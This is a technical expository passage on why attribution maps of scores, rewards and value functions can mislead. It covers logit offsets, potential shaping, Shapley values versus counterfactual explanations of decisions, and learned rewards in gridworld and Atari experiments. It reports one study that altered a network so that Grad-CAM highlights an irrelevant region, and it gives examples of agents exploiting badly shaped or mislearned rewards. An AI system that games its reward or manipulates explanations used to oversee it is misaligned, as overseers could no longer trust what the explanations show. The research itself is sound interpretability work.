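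Explaining a difference also requires a second reply to compare with, and the reasons A beats B may not be the reasons it beats a third reply, C. A lead of 1.0 also looks the same whether both replies are good or both are terrible. This second limitation comes from the data, since comparisons between replies to a single prompt don't record whether either reply was good.

### The same freedom in classifiers and policies

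Softmax, like the Bradley–Terry rule, gives the same probabilities when the same amount is added to every score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) considers adding one function g(x) to every logit of a classifier. This multiplies every term in the softmax formula by e^(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

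Suppose an image classifier has one input, x, which measures how pointed the animal's ears are. The logits are 2x for "cat" and x for "dog", so the probability of "cat" is σ(2x − x) = σ(x). The gradient of the cat logit is 2, which suggests that pointed ears count in favour of "cat". Subtracting 5x from both logits gives −3x and −4x. The probability of "cat" is still σ(x), but the gradient of the cat logit is now −3, which suggests that pointed ears count against "cat". The difference between the logits, cat minus dog, has a gradient of 1 in both versions.

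The problem is more far-reaching in a classifier than in a reward model. A reward model compares replies that share only the prompt, so the offset can depend only on the prompt. A classifier chooses between classes for the same image, so the offset can depend on the whole image and change the gradient for every pixel. Likewise, a chatbot's possible next words share all the text so far, so the offset can depend on all of that text. The argument therefore applies to both scorers and decision-makers if their training depends only on differences between outputs and the explanation reports one of those outputs alone.

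In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made this change to a real network, the 19-layer image classifier VGG19. They summed its activations at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This left the probabilities unchanged and required no retraining. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight the image regions that raise a class's score. For a photo of a soccer ball, the logit-based map from the altered network highlighted the upper-left corner instead of the ball. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze" in that photo, and again for a photo of a dog. Maps based on the probabilities stayed the same. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the term doesn't affect the loss.

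This is a proof of concept with a few images, and the researchers altered the network on purpose. They suggest that something similar could arise by accident, since both versions of the network have the same loss, but they give no example.

A companion paper, Lerma and Lucas's (2023) *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, shows why the maps based on probabilities are safe. If p_c is the probability of class c, its gradient can be written as

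∂p_c/∂x = p_c · [ ∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x ]

The bracket compares the gradient of one logit with the weighted average of the gradients of all the logits, so anything added equally to every logit cancels. However, the gradient of the probability becomes tiny when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, it is about a thousandth of the gradient of the logit difference. Lerma and Lucas generally recommend using probabilities, but concede that methods such as Grad-CAM may work better with logits for this reason. Using the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but the researcher has to choose which class to compare with.

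Even gradients of differences can mislead if two networks agree only approximately. Srinivas and Fleuret imagine adding a very fast, very shallow wave to the loss. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never changes the loss by more than 0.001, but it can change the gradient by as much as 10. Adding the wave to a score difference would have the same effect. Occlusion is much less vulnerable because it compares outputs at two separate inputs, so the wave would change its result by at most 0.002.

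### Why gradients still look sensible

In ordinary trained networks, logit gradients tend to highlight the parts of an image that people consider important, and they help predict how the network responds when someone deletes parts of the image. This is surprising if logit gradients can be anything. A defender of the score can reply that the freedom to add g(x) is harmless if training never produces a misleading g(x).

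Srinivas and Fleuret think that the structure is real but describes something other than the choice of class. They treat e^(zᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability that image x and class i occur together. Dividing this by its sum over all classes gives the usual softmax probability, so the interpretation is consistent with what the classifier outputs. It splits each logit into three parts:

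z_cat(x) = log p(cat | x) + log p(x) + constant

The first part is about the choice of class, and the second is about how common images like x are, whatever their class. Adding g(x) changes only this second part, which all the logits share. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the cat logit shows how to make an image more typical of cat images. The *implicit-density hypothesis* is that gradients look sensible because the distribution of images implied by the logits happens to resemble the real one.

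The researchers tested this by making the resemblance better or worse. They used *score matching*, a statistical method in which "score" means the gradient of a log-probability, not a rating. It tries to match the gradient of the model's log-density to that of the real data. The real gradient is unknown, but minimising the following average over real images has the same effect:

trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½ ‖∇ log p(x)‖²

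The first term measures curvature and the second measures slope. Their sum is low when real images sit near peaks of the model's density. The researchers added an approximation of this sum to the training loss of an 18-layer network for CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 categories. They trained a second version, called anti-score-matching, to make the curvature term worse, and a third with only a penalty on large gradients.

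To see what kinds of images each network scored highly for a given class, the researchers started from random inputs and repeatedly changed them to raise that class's logit. They then tested whether a separate classifier could identify the class from the resulting images.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR100 | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
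| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The researchers then used each network's gradients to find the least important pixels, replaced them with the image's mean value, and measured the network's accuracy. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty did best, and the one with anti-score-matching did worst. To rule out the possibility that the first two might just cope better with damaged images, the researchers again used each network's gradients to choose the pixels but had the ordinary network classify all the resulting images. The score-matched network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary network didn't need.

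This last result makes sense if logit gradients describe what images of a class look like, because a different network can learn that better. It is hard to explain if they mainly describe how a particular network chooses. But this hypothesis isn't established. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images without being designed to fit the distribution of images, so smoother gradients may explain much of the improvement. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its implied distribution is wrong in at least one important way. Srinivas and Fleuret don't know why ordinary training would produce a realistic distribution at all. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers, and recommend checking attribution maps by changes in probability or accuracy instead of a logit.

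### Potential shaping

Agents that act over many steps have a more general version of the prompt offset. Let r(s, a, s') be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s'. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward to

r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This is called *potential shaping*, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it never changes which policies are best. Over three steps, the additions to the agent's total reward are

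[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the last state's term also vanishes over an endless run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In tasks that end, researchers set Φ to zero in the final states. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, not just the best ones.

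An example in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem shows what can go wrong with other changes. A cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal on the right. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 points for each step to the right. A step right now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains a point per round trip and does best by going back and forth forever. With a potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next, a step back loses 4 points instead, and the round trip loses 2, as it did originally. The slides quote a real case in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

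Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that potential shaping is the only change of this type that is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant.

Shaping lowers the expected total after every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This amount is like a prompt offset, with the state in place of the prompt and the actions in place of the replies. In an extreme case, Φ(s) is the best total achievable from s under the original reward. Klassen notes that the best achievable total then becomes zero in every state. A value head that had learned these totals perfectly would output zero everywhere, so there would be nothing for attribution to explain, but the best policy would be the same as before.

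### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Since many reward functions rank policies the same way, a researcher can choose one that is easy to read. Michaud and colleagues had applied attribution maps directly to learned rewards. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) instead searches for a potential that makes the reward as simple as possible, then displays the result. One measure of simplicity is the average size of the reward, which is low if most rewards are near zero. Another is the average change from one reward to the next, which is low if the reward varies smoothly. The method uses only the outputs of the reward function, so it works for any kind of reward model.

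They first tried the method on a 10 × 10 grid, where the reward was 1 at a goal square in the top-right corner and 0 elsewhere. They disguised this reward with three potentials, based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The method recovered something close to the original each time. It also recovered a more complicated reward for following a diagonal path.

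The results were much worse for learned rewards. On the same grids, Jenner and Gleave trained reward models from artificial comparisons and from demonstrations by an expert policy. Preprocessing tended to make the goal somewhat more visible in the comparison-trained models, but the maps remained very noisy. The models trained on demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, preprocessing made two comparison-trained rewards considerably simpler, though some noise remained.

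The noise that remains after preprocessing is useful information. In the car task, the method recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, from two hand-shaped versions, so it can find a simple equivalent when one exists. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise it couldn't remove from the learned rewards was probably real error. Before preprocessing, nobody could have told such errors apart from harmless shaping.

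Jenner and Gleave warn that shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to learn, even though it doesn't change which policy is best. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore behave differently from one trained on the simplified reward that the researcher sees. Ng and colleagues recommended shaping because it can greatly shorten training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains the effect for agents that store an estimated total reward for each action in each state. Shaping affects their learning in the same way as using Φ for the initial estimates, if they choose actions by the differences between estimates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against assuming that this equivalence extends to neural networks.

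Prompt offsets can have a similar side effect. Rafailov and colleagues note that subtracting a suitable baseline for each prompt doesn't change the best policy, but that training can be unstable without one. So an explanation that removes the offset can describe what the ideal chatbot would do but omit something that affected the actual chatbot's training.

One simple way to preprocess a chatbot's reward model is to subtract from each reply's score the average score of other replies to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this with up to twelve reference replies per prompt from two small language models, although they were studying data selection. The subtraction preserves the ranking of the replies to each prompt and makes a typical reply the standard point of comparison. But what counts as typical depends on which model writes the references, and the subtraction discards information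 that can help compare replies across prompts.

### Four levels of information

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) gives a general way to decide how much of a reward function the data determine. It groups all reward functions that would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. The data are sufficient for a purpose if every function in the group leads to the same result. We can apply the same test to explanations and conclude that the data support an attribution only if it is the same for every function in the group.

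For the scorers in question, it is useful to distinguish four levels of information, from the most to the least.

| What the training fixes | Changes it can't detect | Typical scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The raw value | None | A value head trained on total rewards, or a reward model trained on ratings |
| The value up to a prompt offset | Adding any f(x) | A reward model trained on noisy comparisons, if the amount of noise is known |
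| The value up to an offset and a positive scale | Adding any f(x) and multiplying by a positive constant | The same reward model, if the amount of noise is unknown |
| The order only | Any change that preserves the order of replies to each prompt | A reward model trained on perfectly consistent comparisons |

Training on ratings fixes the raw score because any offset from the ratings increases the error. Suppose people rate replies A and B at 4 and 2, and a model gives them 1.6 and 0.6. The errors are −2.4 and −1.4, so the mean squared error is 3.86. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this kind of loss into two parts. In this example, 3.61 comes from the average score being 1.9 too low, and 0.25 comes from the gap between the replies being too small. Adding 1.9 to both scores removes the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Training on comparisons has no counterpart to the first part.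 A verifier that learns the probability that a solution is correct also has a definite zero, because the meaning of a probability of 0.5 doesn't depend on any other solution.

Even so, a loss can determine a score's value only where there is training data. Three of the six reward models with large score differences between prompts had been trained on ratings, yet on HelpSteer2 their scores still varied far more between prompts than the human ratings did.

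Noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones because the rate of disagreement shows the size of the gap between two replies. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if labellers pick A 73% of the time, A leads by 1.0, and if they pick it 90% of the time, A leads by 2.2. If they always pick A, the lead could be any size. In that case, training keeps widening the gap, since the loss falls from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and never reaches zero. The final gap depends on when training stops and on any penalties that limit it.

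These gaps are measured in units of the labellers' noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the rule by assuming that each labeller judges the quality of a reply with some random bias. The gap in score is the gap in quality divided by the typical size of this bias. If more careful labellers pick A 90% of the time instead of 73%, A's lead rises from 1.0 to 2.2, although neither reply has changed. The size of the gap is therefore meaningful as a prediction of these labellers' choices, but it measures quality only up to an unknown positive scale.

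In practice, even this much is uncertain. Skalse and colleagues assume that labellers compare each pair many times, but Sun and colleagues point out that in typical datasets each reply appears in only one comparison, so the network has to infer the size of the gap from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that this needn't matter, because choosing the best reply requires only the correct order. They suggest training an ordinary classifier to learn only the order. But Skalse and colleagues show that the order can fail to determine the best policy when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

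The logits in a softmax classifier or policy also have a free offset, although the probabilities computed from them do not. The implicit reward of a DPO-trained chatbot is a special case. Its training data don't determine the offset, but the formula β log(π/π_ref) does, because it requires the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's replies to be 1. The zero is therefore a mathematical convention and not a human judgement, as with the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

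Developers can also collect data that determine more of the scoring function. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing replies to different prompts. These comparisons depend on r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂), which changes if the two prompts have different offsets. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only a single constant added to every score remains undetermined. In the first example, a labeller's comparisons of replies to polite and impolite prompts would provide evidence about whether "please" deserves +3 or −3.

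The case for explaining the ranking is weakest for a value head. Suppose a chess program reaches a certain kind of position four times, wins three of the games (+1 each) and loses one (−1). A predicted value of 0.5 gives the lowest average squared error, and adding an offset of c to that prediction increases the error by c². If an attribution method assigns +0.2 of the value to an extra pawn, that number depends on how the method treats the other features, but it doesn't include an arbitrary offset. A researcher can also check the predicted value against the results of further games.

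## The case for explaining the decision and its consequences

An attribution can accurately assign +0.2 to an extra pawn without explaining why a chess program chose its move. If the program will keep the pawn whichever move it plays, the pawn adds about the same amount to every move's value and has little influence on the choice. The ranking view recommends comparing the values of two moves, which would cancel the pawn's contribution. But many systems don't compare two scored options. For example, a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses credit if that probability is above some limit. The limit is not part of the score, and it can vary, since a lender may accept a riskier borrower who pays a higher interest rate.

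On the third view, an explanation should account for what the system does. That depends on the score, but also on thresholds, the available alternatives and, for an agent that acts repeatedly, its later behaviour.

### A feature that changes the score but not the decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, construct a system with three input features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. We can think of them as three points in favour of a loan application. The score is

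A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

and the system approves the loan if the score is at least 1. An application with all three features scores 1 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 22. The table shows what each feature adds in each of the six possible orders, first to the score and then to the decision, where approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0.

| Order | Added to the score by A₁, A₂, A₃ | Added to the decision by A₁, A₂, A₃ |
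|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1, 1, 20 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1, 11, 10 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1, 1, 20 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11, 1, 10 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11, 11, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11, 11, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

A₃ has the largest share of the score but does not affect the decision. It adds points only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough for approval by itself. An applicant who saw only the explanation of the score would conclude that A₃ was the main reason for the approval, but the system would have approved the loan without it.

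### Which changes would reverse a decision

Applying the Shapley formula to the decision solves this problem, but the result still doesn't show what would have to change for the decision to be different. Fernández-Loría and colleagues demonstrate this with two more scoring rules, again with a threshold of 1 and all three features present.

| Score | Shapley values of the decision | Smallest removals that reverse it |
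|---|---|---|
| A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁·A₂ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone, or A₂ alone |
| A₁ + A₂ − 2·A₁·A₂ − A₁·A₃ − A₂·A₃ + 3·A₁·A₂·A₃ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone, A₂ alone, or A₃ alone |

The top system approves a loan if either A₁ or A₂ is present, and the middle one requires both. The two systems have identical Shapley values, as did the two scorers that rewarded a source or a worked example.

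In the bottom system, the score with all three features is 1 + 1 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the system approves. Without A₃ the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it refuses. A₃ is therefore essential to this approval, yet its Shapley value is zero. In two of the six orders, A₃ comes last and turns a refusal into an approval. In two others, it comes second and turns an approval into a refusal, because A₁ or A₂ alone scores 1 but scores 0 with A₃. When A₃ comes first, it changes nothing. These effects average to zero, but only the orders in which A₃ comes last show what would happen if this applicant lost A₃ and kept everything else.

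*Dimensions of Power* (2026) states a principle, called counterfactuality, that rules out such results. It requires a feature's share to be positive if removing that feature from the full set lowers the output, zero if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and negative if removing it raises the output. The bottom system violates the principle at A₃. The top system also violates it, because A₁ has a share of 0.5 even though removing A₁ alone doesn't change the decision.

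The problem can also arise outside carefully chosen formulas. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including which changes would reverse its decision. The result covers every method that is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the output being explained, and linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. Shapley values have both properties. The theorem requires only that the class of models be moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, but it doesn't show that these methods fail on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues add that for a precisely stated task, running the model on many altered inputs can work better.

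Fernández-Loría and colleagues propose an explanation of this direct kind. Let C(I) be the decision for input I, and let I′(E) be the same input after resetting the features in a set E to reference values, such as the population average. Then E is a *counterfactual explanation* if

C(I′(E)) ≠ C(I), and C(I′(E′)) = C(I) for every smaller set E′ contained in E

The first condition means that resetting the features in E changes the decision. The second means E contains no unnecessary features. One decision can have several such explanations, which is why we can use the last column of the table to distinguish the three systems.

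Testing every set is impractical when there are many features, so the researchers use a search. It starts with the features that reduce the score most when reset, adds others until the decision changes, and then checks whether a smaller set would have been enough. The search can also assign a penalty to each change. For example, being male may be a correct counterfactual explanation of a heart attack warning, but it is useless as advice. A high penalty on changing that feature directs the search towards daily habits instead.

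### Loan decisions on real data

The researchers tried both kinds of explanation on 71,938 three-year loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 70% of the loans to predict default from 12 features. A simulated lender refused any applicant whose predicted probability of default was above 23%. To make the comparison fair, the researchers computed Shapley values for the decision rather than the probability, with the common SHAP software package.

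The loan amount had the largest Shapley value for each of four refused applicants, but their counterfactual explanations differed. Applicant 1, who wanted $28,000, had six. One was the loan amount alone, since an average amount would have been enough for approval. The other five all combined a below-average income with something else, such as a short credit history or a large monthly instalment. Applicant 4 had the same most important features according to SHAP but fifteen counterfactual explanations, only one of which matched any of Applicant 1's. An average income alone would have been enough for Applicant 4 to be approved.

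The researchers then allowed only Applicant 4's loan amount and income to change. Each had a Shapley value of 0.5, and changing either one would have secured the loan. When the researchers lowered the limit on default risk by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed to change both, but each Shapley value was still 0.5. The model had not changed, so an explanation of the predicted probability would not have shown the difference either.

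Counterfactual explanations, like Shapley values, depend on the choice of reference values. Applicant 1's loan was $16,122 above the average, but only $123 above what the researchers' regression models predicted for similar applicants whom the lender would approve. When the researchers used these predictions as the reference values, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations for all four applicants. Applicant 1 had one explanation left, an income $32,568 below the predicted one, and Applicant 4 went from fifteen explanations to one. Either set of reference values can be appropriate, since an investor may want to know how an application differs from the average, while an applicant may care more about the comparison with similar people who got a loan.

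A decision can also depend on several scoring models. In another simulation, a veterans' charity used one model to predict whether a household would donate and a second to predict how much. It multiplied the two predictions and wrote to the top 5% of households. For one household that received a letter, the average size of past gifts had a negative Shapley value in the second model, which suggests that it counted against sending the letter. Yet the average gift size appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send the letter. An explanation of either model alone would have been a poor guide to the decision.

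These studies show that the two kinds of explanation can disagree even when the model is an ordinary one. Because the studies simulate the decisions and examine only a few cases closely, they don't establish how often this happens.

### When a counterfactual gives bad advice

A true statement about one alternative input can mislead someone who acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would have received it with $14,000 in the account. She gets a better-paid job, saves for two years and applies again.

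Her plan assumes that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt, and that the advice still holds now that she is 34 and earns more. Neither follows from the explanation, which compares two points and gives no information about the region around them. Günther and colleagues show that with a random forest, a popular kind of model for tables of data, an applicant can cross into the approved region and then leave it by moving further in the same direction. The applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank uses such a model.

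They propose that the provider attach an *explanation card* stating where the advice remains valid. In an example based on German credit data, the advice is to save 100 marks. The card adds that saving more would also work, that housing doesn't matter, that changing jobs might alter the result, and that the advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Few applicants would guess that last condition. To write such a card, the provider must examine how the decision varies across a region of inputs, which is much more work than finding one counterfactual.

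### Agents whose actions affect what happens next

A lender's model plays no further part after the decision, but an agent's action changes the situations it meets next, so a feature can affect the action, its result, or both. In the small grid from Beechey and colleagues, the coordinate y had a Shapley value of −0.5 for the predicted total reward, or *return*. North was always the best move, so the agent would collect the same return if it couldn't see y, and y's share of the return actually collected is zero.

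The opposite mistake occurs in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every game is a draw, so the correct value is 0 in every position the agent reaches, and all nine squares have Shapley values of 0. In one such position, the opponent has two noughts in a line and will win unless the agent blocks. If the agent couldn't see those two squares, it might play elsewhere and lose. When the researchers explain the actual return instead of the predicted one, those two squares receive the largest shares.

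Both mistakes have the same cause. Hiding a feature from a value function changes the prediction, but the prediction is still for an agent that sees every feature when it moves. The prediction's Shapley values therefore leave out what the agent would do differently without the feature.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three targets of explanation. They differ in the function v(C) that goes into the Shapley formula, where C is the set of known features and s is the state being explained:

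- For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of a particular action, averaged over the states the agent visits that match s on the known features.
- For predicted return, v(C) is the predicted return, averaged in the same way.
- For actual return, v(C) is the return the agent would collect from s if it acted on the known features alone whenever it was in s, and saw everything elsewhere.

Attribution maps for individual chess moves also aim at behaviour, and some Shapley methods take a whole ranking as the output to be explained.

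The researchers extend their road-sign example to show how the targets of explanation differ. A car passes two junctions. The first sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second has an arrow pointing left and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Both routes from the first junction are equally short, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

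| Target | Arrow and distance at the first junction | Arrow and distance at the second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 each | +0.25 each |
| Predicted return | −0.25 each | +0.25 each |
| Actual return | 0 each | +2.5 each |

At the second junction, the car turns left and collects 9 if it observes either the arrow or the distance. If it observes neither, it turns left half the time, and its average return is (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The two features share the difference of 5. At the first junction, the same kind of information determines the turn but has no effect on the return. It also lowers the prediction, because it shows that the car is still far away.

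A feature can even help the agent while lowering the predicted return. In a simple version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code is AB and the agent guesses AA. It learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a positive share of the actual return because it helps the agent choose its next guess, but a negative share of the predicted return because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

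Information can also reduce the actual return. In another grid, where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10, the agent starts either in the bottom square of a column leading up to the goal or in the square to its left. It should go east from the left square and north from every other square. When the agent starts in the bottom square of the column and has no information, it imitates its average behaviour and goes north with probability 6/7, for an expected return of 6.83. If it learns only that it is in the bottom row, it might be in the left square, so the probability of going north falls to 2/3 and the expected return to 6.5. If it knows its horizontal position, it always goes north, for a return of 7. The Shapley value of the vertical position is ½[(6.5 − 6.83) + (7 − 7)] ≈ −0.17.

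### Assumptions and costs

The 2025 framework paper proves that, for each target, Shapley values are the only shares that satisfy four conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none, combine linearly, be equal for features with equal effects, and be zero for features with no effect. The proof takes v(C) as given, so it can't show what an agent would do if some of its information were missing.

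That choice changes how much credit each feature gets. In the road-sign table, averaging over matching states gives distance as much credit for the turn as the arrow, although the car only follows arrows. This happens because the distance identifies the junction, and therefore the turn. If the researchers instead assume that a car without an arrow turns at random, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets zero. Averaging over matching states measures how informative a feature is about the car's behaviour, not whether the car uses it.

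Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms. Their own 2023 paper explained why a taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal position when it was about to pick up a passenger, but they later found that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their reasoning had seemed to fit the wrong numbers, but it had considered only some of the combinations of known features.

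The calculation also takes a lot of computation. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of known features, and each requires an average over states. For a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, that makes up to about 11 billion terms for a single explanation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses neural networks to estimate the results. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from states with some features hidden. States that differ only in their hidden features give the network the same input, so its best prediction is the average of their action probabilities, which is the required v(C). A second network learns to output the Shapley values directly. Explaining actual return requires another network to estimate what the agent would collect after acting on partial information.

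In a Mastermind game with only 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared errors fell below 0.01, although errors in one network made the next less accurate. To explain behaviour, Beechey and Şimşek also trained the networks on a game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates as in a game with 24 features. This is evidence that the method is computationally feasible at that size, but not that it is accurate, because nobody can calculate the exact values for the larger game. They haven't tested whether the explanations help people, and they call for user studies.

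### What the decision leaves out

Explaining only the decision discards information. For example, the simulated lender refuses both an applicant with a 24% risk of default and one with a 90% risk. In the first three-feature example, removing A₁ cuts the score from 22 to 11 but doesn't change the approval, so an explanation of the decision does not show that the margin has shrunk.

This matters if the threshold may change. Suppose the lender in that example raises it from 1 to 5. A₁ and A₂ together score only 2, so approval now requires A₃ and at least one of the others. The decision's Shapley values for A₁, A₂ and A₃ change from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, while the score's Shapley values remain 6, 6 and 10. The score's values overstated A₃'s importance to the original decision, but they would have been a useful warning of its importance to the new one.

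Counterfactual explanations recover some of the lost information. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated an advertiser that targeted Facebook users whose predicted probability of being over 50 was above 41.1%. One targeted user was a 34-year-old with a predicted probability of 42%. This person had liked at least five pages, including Paul McCartney's, that were each a counterfactual explanation on their own, because removing that one like would have changed the decision. Having several single-page explanations suggests that the decision was close, but the two percentages show it directly. The search for counterfactuals also uses the score to choose which features to try first.

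Near misses are harder to explain when the system takes its default action. If a fraud detector almost flags a payment, an investigator may want to know what raised the suspicion, but the only explanation of the decision may be that there wasn't enough evidence. For this reason, Fernández-Loría and colleagues concentrate on decisions that depart from the default. The problem is smaller for policies that output probabilities, because an explanation of behaviour can include a rise in an action's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 even if the agent still usually does something else.

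For reward models, the most serious objection is that the decision may not exist yet, because the chatbot hasn't been trained. A developer who knows a lender's possible thresholds can test each one with little computation. But to measure how one feature of a reward model affects a chatbot's replies, the developer would have to train the chatbot once with the feature and once without it. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features would require 1,024 training runs.

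## Whether attribution maps of a score show what drives a choice

Retraining an agent is practical when it plays a simple game, so researchers can check directly whether a feature that matters to a learned reward also matters to the agent trained on it. Michaud and colleagues did this with gridworlds and Atari games. They trained each reward network to reproduce the game's true reward on an expert agent's moves, which should make it more accurate than a network trained on noisy human comparisons.

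### Wrong rewards that still train good agents

Their simplest world is an 11 × 11 grid with a goal block in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The agent earns 1 for covering the goal and 0 for every other move. The reward network receives one image from before the move and one from after it. A gradient map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second image, even though the obvious rule is to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is, which works because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

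They tested this guess with hand-made images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on the first, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it was a large negative number. The gradient map had been a good guide to how the network computed its score.

The attribution map was a poor guide to what an agent would learn. In a new world with goals in both corners, the same network gave about 0 instead of 1 for reaching a goal, and slightly less than 0 instead of 0 for everything else. Reaching a goal still scored highest, and agents trained on these wrong numbers did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the world contained an object that deleted all the goals, the network would reward the agent for touching it, and the agent would get no true reward.

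Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time in Atari games and measured how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, while blurring the score display had the largest effect in Seaquest, a submarine game. The Seaquest network could detect a new point by seeing the digits change, without recognising anything else on the screen. This shortcut doesn't work in Breakout because the score display updates one step too late.

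Removing the display left the Breakout network's predictions unchanged and made the Seaquest network's predictions much noisier, as expected from the maps. The researchers then trained agents for 10 million steps in each version of the games and measured the agents' true reward.

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
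| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |

From the maps alone, one would expect removing the display to hurt the Seaquest agent far more than the Breakout agent. But among agents trained on the learned reward, the return fell by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. This comparison is rough because the figures have no error ranges and agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display. Still, there is no sign that the maps predicted how much each agent's return would fall.

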